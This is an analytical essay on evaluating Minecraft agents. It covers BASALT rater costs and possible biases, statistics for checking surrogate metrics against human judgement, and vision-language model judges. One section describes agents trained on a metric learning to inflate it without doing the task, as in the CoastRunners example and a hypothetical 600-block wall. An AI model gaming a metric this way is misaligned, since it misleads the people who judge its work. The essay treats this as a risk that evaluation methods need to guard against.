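Raters can also have preferences about how an agent moves. A rater might prefer an agent that looks around naturally to one that jerks the camera, even if both build the same waterfall.

On BASALT's 2022 waterfall and house forms, the question about which player seemed more human-like came directly before the overall verdict. That order could have encouraged raters to consider human-likeness in their verdict. One rater on the animal pen task wrote that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". But the winner had completed the task, so it would presumably have won anyway.

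In 2021, Shah and colleagues had raters judge human-likeness in separate comparisons, with a separate prize. KAIROS won both that prize and the main contest. This is weak evidence that the two results are connected, because with ten teams, the same team would win both by chance about one time in ten.

Milani and colleagues do not report how often the two answers matched in 2022, but anyone can work it out from the released data. A close match wouldn't prove that raters were biased, because the two human experts were much better at the tasks than any program and presumably also looked human. Competence itself may also make play look human.

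A fairer analysis would leave out the experts and keep only pairs in which both players did equally well on the factual questions, for instance where both made a waterfall and ended the video facing it. If the more human-like player still won most of these comparisons, that would suggest that raters' preference for human-like play affected their verdicts, although that player might also have taken the better picture. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show half the raters a waterfall with smooth camera movements and the other half the same waterfall with jerky ones, or ask half of them about human-likeness only after the verdict.

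Whether such an effect counts as a bias depends on the agent's purpose. Seeming human could be an advantage in an agent that plays alongside people, but it has little to do with whether an agent's waterfall is scenic.

### One number or a spread of opinions

In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues treated variation between raters mainly as noise. They planned to reduce it by showing raters examples first, and to overcome the rest by collecting enough comparisons. This makes sense for a contest, which has to pick a winner, because the average opinion of a broad panel is a fair way to do so.

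Averaging scores doesn't resolve disagreement between raters. Suppose every rater gives one house 6 out of 10, while half give another house 10 and the other half give it 2. Both houses average 6. Adding more raters would make that average more precise without showing that raters are split on the second house. Shah and colleagues noted a similar limit in training AI systems on human feedback, which can match a particular person's judgement but can't settle cases where people reasonably disagree.

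Hopkins and colleagues want evaluators to report disagreement among professionals instead of averaging it away. They argue that an AI model should reliably get things right where professionals agree, and let users steer it towards what they like where professionals differ. This is more useful than a single rating for someone who wants a house built, because their taste may differ from the average rater's.

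Differences in leniency and careless scoring also contribute to the spread of raw scores, so treating all of it as taste exaggerates how much people's preferences differ. If raters judged even a small share of the episodes twice, researchers could estimate the error and then publish the average, the full distribution of scores and the part of the spread that carelessness probably explains.

A contest can sometimes avoid combining judges' opinions by letting each judge award a separate prize. For BASALT's 2022 research prizes, Milani and colleagues let each of five advisers give $1,000 to the team of their choice. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. The advisers were judging the research ideas as well as how well the agents played, and KABasalt had come last of the eleven teams listed in the main ranking.

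## Working out the labour cost of human evaluation

Broader panels and repeated ratings make human judgement more reliable, but they cost more. Milani and colleagues published unusually full figures for the 2022 BASALT contest. They spent $14,849.16 on collecting judgements and obtained 3,049 usable comparisons, which took the raters about 273 hours.

### The price of one comparison

The total works out to $4.87 per usable comparison. Since 1,135 of these comparisons were draws, the cost was about $7.76 for each of the 1,914 that had a winner. The second figure somewhat overstates the waste, because a draw still reduces the uncertainty in both agents' ratings.

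Raters received only $3.75 per judgement. At that rate the usable comparisons cost $11,434, which leaves $3,415 that Milani and colleagues do not itemise. Some of this went to bonuses for workers who helped fix problems with the form. If the organisers paid for the 417 answers they later discarded, that would explain another $1,564. Amazon's commission may account for some of the rest.

The organisers set the fee by assuming that an answer would take 15 minutes, at $15 an hour. Raters took about a third of that time, so they earned nearly three times the intended wage. A fee based on the actual time would have been about $1.35 per answer, and raters' pay for the usable comparisons would have come to about $4,100. A small pilot would have revealed how long an answer took. The extra money may have attracted more careful workers, but we can't tell from these figures.

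Milani and colleagues give the average time as 5.12 minutes, but their table of times adds up to 985,155 seconds, or 5.39 minutes per usable comparison. The lower average may include the discarded answers, which would then have taken about 3.2 minutes each. That would be plausible for careless work, but it is only a guess, and the gap is too small to matter much for a budget.

| Task | Rater hours | Minutes per comparison | Cost per comparison with a winner |
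|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 60 | 5.0 | $6.75 |
| Waterfall | 56 | 4.9 | $7.04 |
| Animal pen | 81 | 5.3 | $8.73 |
| House | 76 | 6.3 | $8.66 |

(The last column spreads the whole bill evenly over the comparisons.)

The figure for the house task is a little worrying, because raters took only 6.3 minutes on average to watch two videos side by side, answer nine questions and write a justification. An episode could last 12 minutes, and the people who recorded demonstrations took 6.5 minutes on average. Some agents may have stopped early, but some raters probably skipped through the videos. They had a reason to, since the flat fee was the same for long and short videos.

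A new study should budget from minutes instead of copying the 2022 prices. If *w* is the hourly wage, *t* the hours per answer, *f* the extra spending as a share of wages, and *q* the share of answers that survive screening, then

cost per usable comparison = *wt*(1 + *f*) / *q*.

For BASALT, *q* was 0.88, and *f* was about 0.14 if the organisers paid for every answer. At $20 an hour, the rate earned by the contractors who recorded BASALT's demonstrations, and with the other figures unchanged, a usable comparison costs about $2.33, and 3,049 of them cost about $7,100.

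### How the bill grows

Comparing every agent with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* agents, or 136 for the 17 agents of 2022. Milani and colleagues mention ten test seeds in their retrospective, so one judgement of each pair on every seed and task would take

136 × 4 × 10 = 5,440 comparisons,

or about $26,500 and 490 hours at BASALT's rates. The eleven seeds they list in the later dataset would raise the price to about $29,100. Having three raters judge each pair of videos would triple it.

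Doubling the number of agents to 34 produces 561 pairs and raises the cost with ten seeds to about $109,000. Scoring each video individually avoids this growth, because 17 agents on four tasks and ten seeds produce only 680 videos, but the researchers have to correct for raters' leniency.

BASALT managed with 3,049 comparisons, 56% of the full set, because a rating system can rank two agents through opponents they share. The server also avoided predictable comparisons, which are less informative. Ignoring draws, the expected information from a comparison is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, where *p* is the chance that one side wins. An even match gives 1 bit and a match that an expert wins 99% of the time gives 0.08, so the even match is about twelve times as informative for the same fee.

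If BASALT's roughly 90 comparisons per agent on each task are enough however many agents are evaluated, doubling the number of agents only doubles the cost, to about $30,000 instead of $109,000.

Even the 2022 cost of about $870 per agent is far more than the organisers, Shah and colleagues, expected in their 2021 proposal, which estimated about $100 per submission. At 2022 prices, $100 per agent would have paid for about ten appearances per task.

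### Close contests are expensive

The number of judgements needed depends mostly on how close the agents are. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting which of two agents people prefer, using the usual 5% significance level. A standard sample-size formula gives roughly these numbers:

| Share preferring the better agent | Judgements with a winner | Cost at $7.76 each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | $80 |
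| 70% | 47 | $360 |
| 60% | 194 | $1,500 |
| 55% | 783 | $6,100 |

Halving the preference's distance from an even split roughly quadruples the cost. Comparisons between closely matched agents also end in draws more often. At the 80% draw rate of 2021, a judgement with a winner would cost about $24 at 2022 prices, and the last row would cost about $19,000. Organisers can therefore separate good agents from bad ones for very little money, but fairly awarding a prize that depends on the exact order of the top three can be very expensive.

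The table assumes independent judgements. If hundreds of people judged the same eleven pairs of videos, we would learn which videos people prefer, but not whether one agent was lucky on those eleven seeds.

### Work that the bill leaves out

The $14,849 covers collecting the answers, but not the organisers' time. They built a rating site, wrote a quiz on Minecraft, chose example videos and read the written justifications. The usable justifications total 114,070 words, which would take about eight hours to read at 240 words a minute, not counting the time needed to check for duplicates. Two of the organisers also played every test seed to provide the human reference, which could have taken each of them up to four and a half hours. Shah and colleagues also had to get a university ethics board to approve their procedures.

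Delays can be a bigger problem than the hours of work. The 2021 proposal allowed two weeks for evaluation and two more for checking the winners. Shah and colleagues announced the winners only about a week before the workshop, although they had received fewer submissions than expected. New evaluation systems caused some technical problems, and the team also had to inspect the leading entries' code and retrain their agents, which took up to four days of computing per entry. They advise future organisers to leave three months between the submission deadline and the workshop.

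The 2022 experience supports that advice. The 65 raters gave their answers between November 2022 and January 2023, although their 273 hours of work averaged only about four hours each. Hiring more raters might have shortened this stage, but it wouldn't have sped up building the site or checking the code.

Later teams can avoid some of this work by reusing the released code for the rating site, but they still need to recruit raters and read the answers.

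### What a tight budget rules out

Most research groups can't spend $15,000 on judging, so they economise. Each way of doing this limits what they can conclude:

| Economy | What it saves | What the results can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of raters | Recruitment and screening | Whether people outside the panel would agree |
| Two or three seeds | Recording and judging videos | Whether the agent copes with new worlds |
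| No repeated ratings | About 10% of the budget, if a tenth would be repeats | Whether raters disagree because of taste or carelessness |
| Few comparisons per agent | Rater pay | The order of closely matched agents |
| Only an overall verdict | Part of the time per answer | Why an agent won, or whether it finished the task |

Cutting seeds is probably the most tempting way to save labour, but even BASALT's eleven are few. An agent that succeeds on four of eleven seeds could have a true success rate between about 15% and 65%. Adding raters can't narrow that range, because it comes from having only eleven episodes.

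The detailed questions seem worth keeping. Each of the 27,905 answers on the BASALT form cost only about 53 cents, because a rater who has already watched two videos can answer another question quickly. Repeated ratings are also fairly cheap, since showing a tenth of the 3,049 comparisons to the same raters again would have cost about $1,500.

*Towards Evaluating Generalist Agents* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *MCU*, used much less labour, with 20 hours of judging for videos that covered 60 tasks. If each judgement took as long as in BASALT, that would produce about 220 judgements, or fewer than four per task. That could be enough to check a model judge overall, but not to find which tasks it judges badly.

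### Reusing stored comparisons

A team can avoid new rating work by reusing judgements that have already been collected. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), a paper on the method behind UniTeam's agent, gives the contest organisers' ranking as its evaluation by human viewers. However, the ranking applies only to the agent that people watched, so any later change to the agent needs new judgements.

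A reused ranking also keeps its original uncertainty. The paper correctly points out that every other learning-based entry had a lower published average than UniTeam's. But UniTeam led voggite, the next team, by only 0.07, a lead that another round of judging could easily reverse.

Adding a new agent to the stored 2022 comparisons costs much less than rerunning the whole tournament. Giving it 90 comparisons on each of the four tasks, as many as the existing agents had, takes 360 comparisons and costs about $1,750 at BASALT's rates. Comparing it once with each of the 17 stored agents on each of the eleven seeds in every task takes 748 comparisons and costs about $3,600.

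The savings depend on new raters judging roughly as the 2022 raters did. People who have since watched much better agents may be less impressed by a crude hut. A team could check this by having its raters judge 100 of the old pairs, for about $490, and comparing their verdicts with the original ones.

The stored agents may also be the wrong opponents, because none of them falls in the wide gap between GoUp, the best program, and the weaker human expert. A new agent in that gap would beat nearly every program and lose nearly every comparison with the experts, so most of its results would be predictable and its rating would stay imprecise. If two new agents fell in the gap, raters would have to compare them directly with each other.

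The test seeds are now public too, so a developer could tune an agent to those worlds. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that researchers may overfit to the BASALT tasks and give a false impression of progress. They call the stored comparisons a preliminary leaderboard, which seems right because a team can use them to decide whether to run a larger evaluation of a new agent, preferably on fresh seeds.

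### Paying for a model judge

Zheng and colleagues report in *MCU* that human raters cost 8.1 times as much as their model judge and took 4.8 times as long on 30 samples. If the same cost ratio held for BASALT, a comparison would cost about 60 cents, and the full set of 5,440 about $3,300 instead of $26,500.

That ratio may not hold for other evaluations, because it depends on the raters' wages and the price of the model, and Zheng and colleagues report neither. If their raters had earned half as much, the same model would have been only about four times cheaper. A model could save much more when it replaces raters paid roughly $42 an hour, as BASALT's were, than when it replaces raters paid $15. Model prices also change, and a newer judge may cost more or less per image than the GPT-4o used in *MCU*.

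Thirty samples are also too few for a precise figure. In BASALT, the spread of rating times was nearly as large as the average. If the spread here is similar, the true speed advantage could be anywhere from about 3.3 to 6.3 times, based on chance variation in the human times alone. Elapsed time is even harder to predict because a team can run many model calls at once or hire many people.

The cost of using a model as the judge grows with the length of the video. Zheng and colleagues give their judge one frame in every 30, or one image every 1.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. A five-minute episode produces 200 images, and a comparison of two 12-minute house videos produces 960. They suggest sampling more often to catch small details in crafting tasks, but doubling the sampling rate would roughly double the number of images to pay for.

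A team must also pay people to check the model's judgements. Suppose it buys 300 human comparisons at $4.87 each, and the model then costs 60 cents per comparison. The check costs about $1,460, so the model starts to save money after judging about 340 comparisons. For a single small study, having people do all the judging would be simpler. For a developer who scores a new version of an agent every week, the model would soon be far cheaper, provided it judges accurately enough and the developer repeats the check when the agents change.

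## Testing whether a surrogate metric agrees with human judgement

Before a team relies on a cheap surrogate metric, it needs some human judgements to check the metric against. If block counts ranked agents as people do, a team could avoid most of what BASALT spent on raters. Such checks are rare. In 2021, Hervé and Salge found few earlier attempts to compare automatic measures of game content with human opinion, and none in Minecraft. Milani and colleagues computed their click and key-press counts on recordings of people, but their raters judged a different set of videos, mostly of programs, so their figures don't show how well the counts match the raters' verdicts.

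### How to run the test

1. **Score the same episodes both ways.** The metric should come from the same recordings that the raters watch. Otherwise, an agent might get a high count from a lucky episode and a low mark from an unlucky one.
2. **Correlate within each task.** People made about 180 right clicks per house but only 20 to 40 per waterfall. If raters also gave houses higher marks than waterfalls, pooling the tasks would produce a positive correlation even if clicks had nothing to do with quality in either.
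3. **Report the uncertainty.** This depends mainly on the number of agents.
4. **Check the result on new agents.** The team should fix the formula first, so that it can't adjust the metric to fit them.

The team also has to decide whether to correlate scores for single episodes or each agent's average, because the two can give very different results. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between a metric and human ratings of individual answers from question-answering systems, but notes that several metrics correlate well with human ratings once each system's scores are averaged. Agreement on averages is enough for ranking agents, but picking out the best episodes or using the metric as a training reward requires agreement on single episodes.

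For a correlation *r* across *n* agents, a standard way to get a 95% interval is to compute

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert both ends back to correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.8, this gives:

| Agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

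Recording more episodes of the same six agents makes each average more precise, but there are still only six points.

Raters' inconsistency also limits how closely a metric can correlate with their marks. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that no metric can match noisy human labels perfectly, and that repeating a study could give a different result. If two raters' marks correlate at *ρ*, a metric that matched the average opinion exactly would correlate with one rater's marks at only √*ρ*. For the creativity marks in *MCU*, where *ρ* was 0.69, this limit is 0.83, so a correlation of 0.75 would be a very good result.

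Checking a metric on new agents matters most when a team has tried many metrics. If the team tests 14 independent metrics that are all uncorrelated with human judgement, each at the usual 5% level, it has about a 51% chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation.

### A high correlation caused by one bad agent

Suppose six agents build village houses. A program counts the blocks each agent places, and raters score the houses out of ten. One agent acts at random and never places a block.

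| Agent | Blocks placed | Human mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| A | 160 | 7 |
| B | 170 | 8 |
| C | 180 | 6 |
| D | 190 | 7.5 |
| E | 200 | 6.5 |

The high correlation between block count and the raters' judgements depends on the random agent. Across all six agents, the Pearson correlation is 0.93, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.99. It falls to −0.30 when the random agent is excluded. E ranks first by block count, but the raters ranked it fourth of the five real builders.

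The random agent is so far from the others that the best-fitting line has to run from it to the cluster of builders, and the differences within the cluster hardly matter. Two other calculations expose the problem:

- **Spearman's rank correlation** replaces each value with its rank, so an extreme agent counts only as last. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Here Σ*d*² is 26, which gives 0.26.
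- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. The block count gets all five pairs with the random agent right, but only four of the ten pairs of real builders, which is worse than tossing a coin.

In machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that a single outlier among English–German systems pushed every metric's correlation with human judgement above 0.97. But removing an outlier can hide a metric's mistake. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one outlier too highly, so the correlation rose when it was removed. It is better to report the correlation with and without the outlier.

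### Curiosity measures and an agent that did nothing

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) looked for measures that could evaluate agents when no task reward is available. They ran seven agents on three Atari games and five of those agents on a Minecraft tree-chopping task, which gave 26 pairs of agent and game. The agents included some that learned from the game's reward, some that looked for novelty, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

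They computed three measures that other researchers have used to make agents curious:

- **Input entropy** is high when an agent sees many different images and sees them about equally often.
- **Information gain** measures how much the agent's experience reveals about how the game responds to its actions.
- **Empowerment** measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next.

They then compared each measure with the task reward and with similarity to human play:

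| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Task reward correlated with human similarity at 0.67. Matusch and colleagues conclude that entropy and information gain may be better guides than reward for making agents behave like people.

However, no person judged these agents. A program shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels. "Human similarity" is the number of distinct shrunken images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. An agent that sees more images has more chances to match a human's, so part of the correlation with entropy may come from how the two are measured. The correlation with task reward also depended on the formula, falling from 0.67 to 0.26 with a second measure of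 similarity, although the correlation with entropy stayed fairly high at 0.77.

The correlation of 0.98 between entropy and reward in Minecraft is weak evidence because it depends on one of the five agents, which did nothing and came last on both measures. Recalculating from the published values without that agent gives a correlation of about −0.2. This figure is rough because the other four agents earned almost identical rewards, and the paper rounds them. Matusch and colleagues also warn that the correlations for single games are not statistically significant.

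The random agent ranked first by entropy in Minecraft, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images.

### Settlement metrics and GDMC judges

Hervé and Salge's 2021 study addresses quality more directly because it used expert judges' scores from GDMC, the settlement-building contest. They could analyse ten of the 18 entries from 2018 to 2020. Two of the others scored zero, and six did not work with their software.

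They ran each generator at the same 20 locations, although two generators crashed partway through, after 12 and 6 runs. They then averaged 14 metrics for each generator and compared them with the judges' average scores, using Spearman's correlation. Some metrics came from platform games such as Super Mario. Others counted useful types of Minecraft block as a share of everything the generator had added. These are seven of the 14:

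| Metric | Overall | Adaptability | Functionality | Narrative | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional blocks (beds, chests, anvils) | **0.84** | 0.75 | **0.85** | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Food blocks | **0.82** | 0.54 | **0.81** | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Number of block types | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.55 | **0.81** | 0.70 |
| Blocks that give light | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Use of materials found nearby | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
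| Decorative blocks | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Density of surfaces to stand on | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Only the five correlations in bold had a *p*-value below 0.01. None of the 14 metrics reached that level for adaptability or aesthetics.

A metric's name was a poor guide to what it predicted. Hervé and Salge designed the count of decorative blocks, such as glass and coloured wool, to capture looks, but it correlated with the aesthetics score at only 0.32, compared with 0.73 for the count of light sources. The measure of local materials was meant to reflect adaptation to the surroundings, but it correlated less with adaptability than with any other criterion.

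Ten generators are very few for testing 70 correlations. By chance, about 0.7 of the *p*-values should fall below 0.01, so five is more than luck would usually produce. But the five results aren't independent, since functional blocks and food correlate at 0.78 and the overall score includes functionality. A strict correction for 70 tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.0007, and the lowest here was 0.002. The highest correlation was 0.85, with a rough interval from about 0.4 to 0.97. Hervé and Salge call the result "relatively weak" and say that chance could explain some of it.

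The study also departs from the first step of the procedure. The judges saw three maps, which changed each year, but the study computed its metrics on 20 other locations. Hervé and Salge argue that a metric's average is a property of the generator. This is more plausible for block variety, which differed clearly between generators, than for density, where their values overlapped heavily.

A follow-up study, *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (Hervé and Salge, 2022), analysed new generators, using all 20 entries from the 2021 contest on the two maps used for judging. An isovist is everything visible from a given spot. A program computed the isovists for a sample of the places where a player could stand, and measured properties such as the visible area, the length of the longest view and the number of block types in sight.

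Visible block variety did best, correlating with functionality, aesthetics and the overall score (p < 0.01 for each). This is encouraging because variety had already looked promising in the first study, but it isn't an exact replication. The new metric counts only the blocks a player can see, and the 2021 result was for narrative rather than any of these three scores.

This work hasn't produced a general measure of quality. In *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis*, Hervé, Withington and colleagues (2023) still write that most metrics "don't align with the perceived quality of generated content".

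### Correlations above 0.90 from four systems

The highest correlations come from Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Craft*. Their system turns a text description into a two-dimensional indoor scene, not a Minecraft world, for computer-controlled characters to live in. They scored the scenes with eight automatic metrics, including the share of objects that don't collide and how well the rooms connect. A vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced several of the scores, so not all eight are surrogates computed from game data.

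Five experienced game players compared scenes from four systems on 150 instructions. They chose the better of two scenes on layout, richness of content and fit with the description. The metrics' correlations with the players' choices ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in absolute value and averaged 0.95. Sun and colleagues conclude that the metrics are reliable stand-ins for human preference.

The players agreed with each other reasonably well. Kappa was 0.61 for layout, 0.54 for richness and 0.65 for fit. When players choose each of two options about equally often, a kappa of 0.60 means that two players agree about 80% of the time.

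The correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because they are based on only four points. Correlating the published averages for the four systems reproduces the layout figures almost exactly, so the 150 instructions made each point more precise but didn't add any points. With four points and normally distributed scores, two unrelated measures have a 1 − |*r*| chance of correlating at least as strongly as *r* in either direction. A correlation at least as strong as 0.90 in either direction would therefore occur by chance one time in ten. All eight high correlations come from the same four systems, so they are not independent evidence.

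The four systems also included a clear winner and a clear loser. On layout, players preferred Sun and colleagues' own system in 78% of its comparisons and the weakest in 28%. The other two won 47% and 46%, and two of the three layout metrics ranked them in the opposite order to the players. This error is minor because the players' preferences were so close, but the study therefore provides little evidence about whether the metrics can rank systems of similar quality.

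### Fast proxies and live interaction

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) reports a larger test, set in the Playhouse, a simulated house with furniture and movable objects. A person gives an instruction such as "take the ball from the shelf" or asks a question, and the agent responds.

The team's standard was live interaction, in which people gave agents instructions and judged the results as they played. Each agent needed about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or more than 180 hours of play. The team compared these scores with three quicker measures:

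| Measure | How it works | Spearman correlation with live scores |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | A program sets a task and checks for success | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | People watch short recordings and mark success or failure | 0.81 |

Log probability did worst because it weights all actions equally. Agents do nothing for much of an episode, so predicting those moments well can outweigh getting one crucial grasp wrong. It helped identify poor agents, but many of the better ones had almost the same score.

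Scripted tasks measure behaviour directly, but somebody has to define success for each one, for example by deciding how high an agent must raise an object for it to count as "lifted". An agent could also do well on an object-handling test but be unable to speak, which would make it a poor partner for a person.

The Standardised Test Suite keeps human judgement but removes the live conversation. It works as follows:

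1. Researchers choose scenes from recordings of two people playing together. The first version had ten scenes in each of 16 categories.
2. The program replays the start of a scene, and the agent has to follow the original player's actions.
3. At a chosen moment, often just after the instruction, the agent takes control for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scene, which gives 1,600 recordings.
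4. People watch the recordings and mark the moment of success or failure.
5. The agent's score is the share of recordings in which it succeeded.

This took less than a sixth of the human time of live evaluation. Every agent also faced the same situations, whereas people in live sessions tended to give weaker agents easier instructions. That tendency makes the live scores a slightly unfair standard and may have lowered all three correlations.

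The paper doesn't state how many agents the correlations cover, but the *p*-values imply about 19. The rough intervals for the Test Suite (0.5 to 0.93) and the scripted tasks (0.2 to 0.86) overlap a lot, so the Test Suite's advantage is likely but not certain.

The judges of the recordings also made mistakes. They agreed with reference answers about 90% of the time. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that judges had marked as failures and attributed 41 of those failures to the judging, because the judge had made an error, had been too strict or had faced an ambiguous case.

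The same method could work for Minecraft tasks if researchers can restore the game to an exact earlier state. An agent could take over when already standing on a hillside with a bucket, so raters wouldn't have to watch it climb. The method is less suitable for tasks with a partner, because in the Playhouse the other player stood still once the agent took control.

### The waterfall in the wrong place

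Even an accurate success check can miss differences that human raters notice. In the BASALT waterfall task, GoUp created waterfalls at nearly the human rate, but raters judged it clearly worse than the experts at choosing a location and taking a picture.

A program that detected newly placed water would probably have matched the raters' judgements of whether GoUp had made a waterfall. It would also have made GoUp seem almost as good as humans at the task, even though the instructions ask for a beautiful waterfall and a scenic picture. Milani and colleagues warn that a simple success rate would hide these differences.

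A small change to the check can alter the result considerably. Ryu and colleagues' stricter check also requires the waterfall to be in view at the end, and GoUp passed it in only 36% of episodes. This check rejects some bad pictures, but it doesn't detect whether the agent chose a bad hillside.

On the cave task, a success check can miss skills that raters notice. GoUp often failed to find a cave, but raters thought it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have one. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was the weak part. A developer who saw only the low success rate might have worked on the agent's navigation instead.

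### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate only has to be accurate enough for the decision that depends on it. The easiest use is to catch agents that do nothing. Suppose raters find that 40 of 200 house-building episodes contain no real attempt at a house. A program that flags every episode with fewer than five blocks placed catches 38 of those 40 and wrongly flags four others. A team could safely use it to avoid paying people to watch most of the episodes with no real attempt, even if block counts had no relation to quality in the rest.

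A rule for flagging failed episodes can also flag good ones. In the BASALT recordings, one player found a cave and ended the episode in under three seconds, with at most 60 steps of movement. A rule that flagged low movement would have marked this excellent performance as a failure. Someone should therefore check a sample of the flagged episodes before discarding them.

Choosing between two good agents is much harder. Research on text metrics is consistent with the Playhouse results. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes earlier work in which metrics based on matching words identified poor systems fairly well but were poor at separating medium from high quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with one written by a person, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. When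 they compared only systems whose ROUGE scores differed by the small amounts common in practice, their best estimate of its correlation with human judgement was near zero.

A surrogate metric that separates a random agent from a human expert may be useless for choosing between this week's version of an agent and last week's. Teams should therefore test a surrogate on agents as close in quality as those they want to compare.

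### Why agreement can vanish after training

All these tests use agents that weren't trying to raise the surrogate, so passing them doesn't show that it will still agree with human judgement once agents are trained on it. In the tested agents, a high block count and a good house often both come from knowing how to build. An agent trained on the count can learn to raise it without building a better house, as the CoastRunners agent learned to score points without finishing the race.

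Suppose a team adds a seventh agent to the earlier example and trains it to place as many blocks as possible. It builds a long, low wall of 600 blocks, which raters give 2 out of 10. The correlation falls from 0.93 across the original six agents to −0.22 across all seven, even though the original six and their marks haven't changed.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* describes a real case from text summarisation, a contest in which developers optimised their systems for ROUGE until the scores matched those of summaries written by people. After that, a high ROUGE score did not help to determine whether a machine's summary was as good as a person's.

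Hervé and Salge also warn against simply maximising their settlement metrics, since using every type of block in Minecraft, or as many lights as possible, wouldn't make a good village. In Super Mario, they note, a program can first check that a level is playable, so optimising a metric only means choosing among acceptable levels. They don't know what an equivalent check for a settlement would be.

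Teams can reduce the risk by keeping at least one metric out of training, as Novoseller and colleagues did with their log count. They should also repeat the human check on the newly trained agents, focusing on the highest-scoring episodes, where exploits are most likely to appear. At BASALT's prices, 50 of these comparisons would cost about $240. If raters no longer prefer the higher-scoring episode in most pairs, the team should stop training on the metric.

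## Using a vision-language model as the judge

A model judge responds to what is on the screen, so it can score how a waterfall looks, which a block count can't. Its scores are useful only if they resemble the ones people would give, so model judges need the same checks against people as surrogate metrics do. Among the early judges for Minecraft, MineCLIP measures how well a video matches a sentence, while those that followed give a general-purpose model written instructions.

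### Matching video to text

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced about 3,100 Minecraft tasks and a judge called MineCLIP. Half of the tasks were creative, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", which a program can't easily score.

To train MineCLIP, they collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, or about 33 years of footage. Players often describe what they are doing, so the subtitles serve as free labels. The training works like this:

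1. One part of the network turns a clip of 16 frames into a list of numbers, *v*.
2. Another part turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, *t*.
3. The similarity of the two is *s* = *v*·*t* / (|*v*||*t*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.
4. Training adjusts the network until each clip is more similar to its own subtitle than to the subtitles of other clips.

In the usual form of this method, step 4 increases the following value for each clip *i* in a batch: exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*). *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between clip *i* and subtitle *j*, and *τ* controls how much small differences in similarity affect the value.

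MineCLIP scores an agent by measuring the similarity between the instruction and a clip of the agent's play. It needs no written criteria and is fast enough to run during training.

The score is a weak measure of quality because narrators say "let's build a house" over footage of both good and bad houses. A high similarity mainly shows that the clip looks like footage in which people talk about houses. An agent walking past a village house might score quite well without placing a block. The clips are also short. If the 16 frames are consecutive, they cover less than a second of play at Minecraft's 20 frames a second.

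Fan and colleagues reported that a vision-language model's judgements agreed closely with people's on the tasks they tested. Zhang and colleagues objected that the relation between such a model's score and the actual outcome is unknown.

### Writing criteria, then applying them

AutoEval, the judge in *MCU*, uses GPT-4o to write a marking scheme and then to apply it:

1. GPT-4o receives the name of the task and writes criteria under six headings, such as task progress and creative attempts. For building a house, the progress criteria in the prompt's example ask whether the agent built four walls, a roof and a door.
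2. A program takes one frame in every 30 from the recording.
3. GPT-4o looks at the frames and lists evidence for each heading, in at most 50 words and without copying phrases from the criteria.
4. It gives a score under each heading.
5. To compare two recordings, the system compares their scores.

Zheng and colleagues added the first step because GPT-4o did worse in early trials when they asked for a score without criteria. The third step lets researchers check the evidence behind a verdict. If the evidence mentions a roof and the house has none, they know the verdict is unreliable, but correct evidence doesn't guarantee a sensible score.

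The scoring prompt also contains some rules specific to the game. Materials that the agent received at the start don't count as progress, and neither do artistic qualities. GPT-4o must ignore any text in the video, which is a sensible precaution because players can put up signs in the game.

What GPT-4o writes in the first step defines the task. In the prompt's example for decorating a tree, the progress criteria are that there is a tree and that the agent put something on it. One block of dirt on a branch would satisfy both. The example covers the tree's appearance under the creativity heading, so a team that reads only the progress score could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had decorated the tree.

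### GPT-4V against 49 people

*Creative Agents* reports the earlier of the two tests of prompted judges. It compares four agents in six pairs on each of 20 building instructions, for a total of 120 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues counted how often GPT-4V ranked the two agents in the same order as the pooled human evaluators did.

They agreed on 62.5% of the direct choices between two buildings and on 67% of the comparisons based on overall scores. For individual criteria, agreement was 68% on correctness and 71%, 62% and 52% on the other three. Those three are probably complexity, quality and functionality, respectively, assuming the paper kept its usual order.

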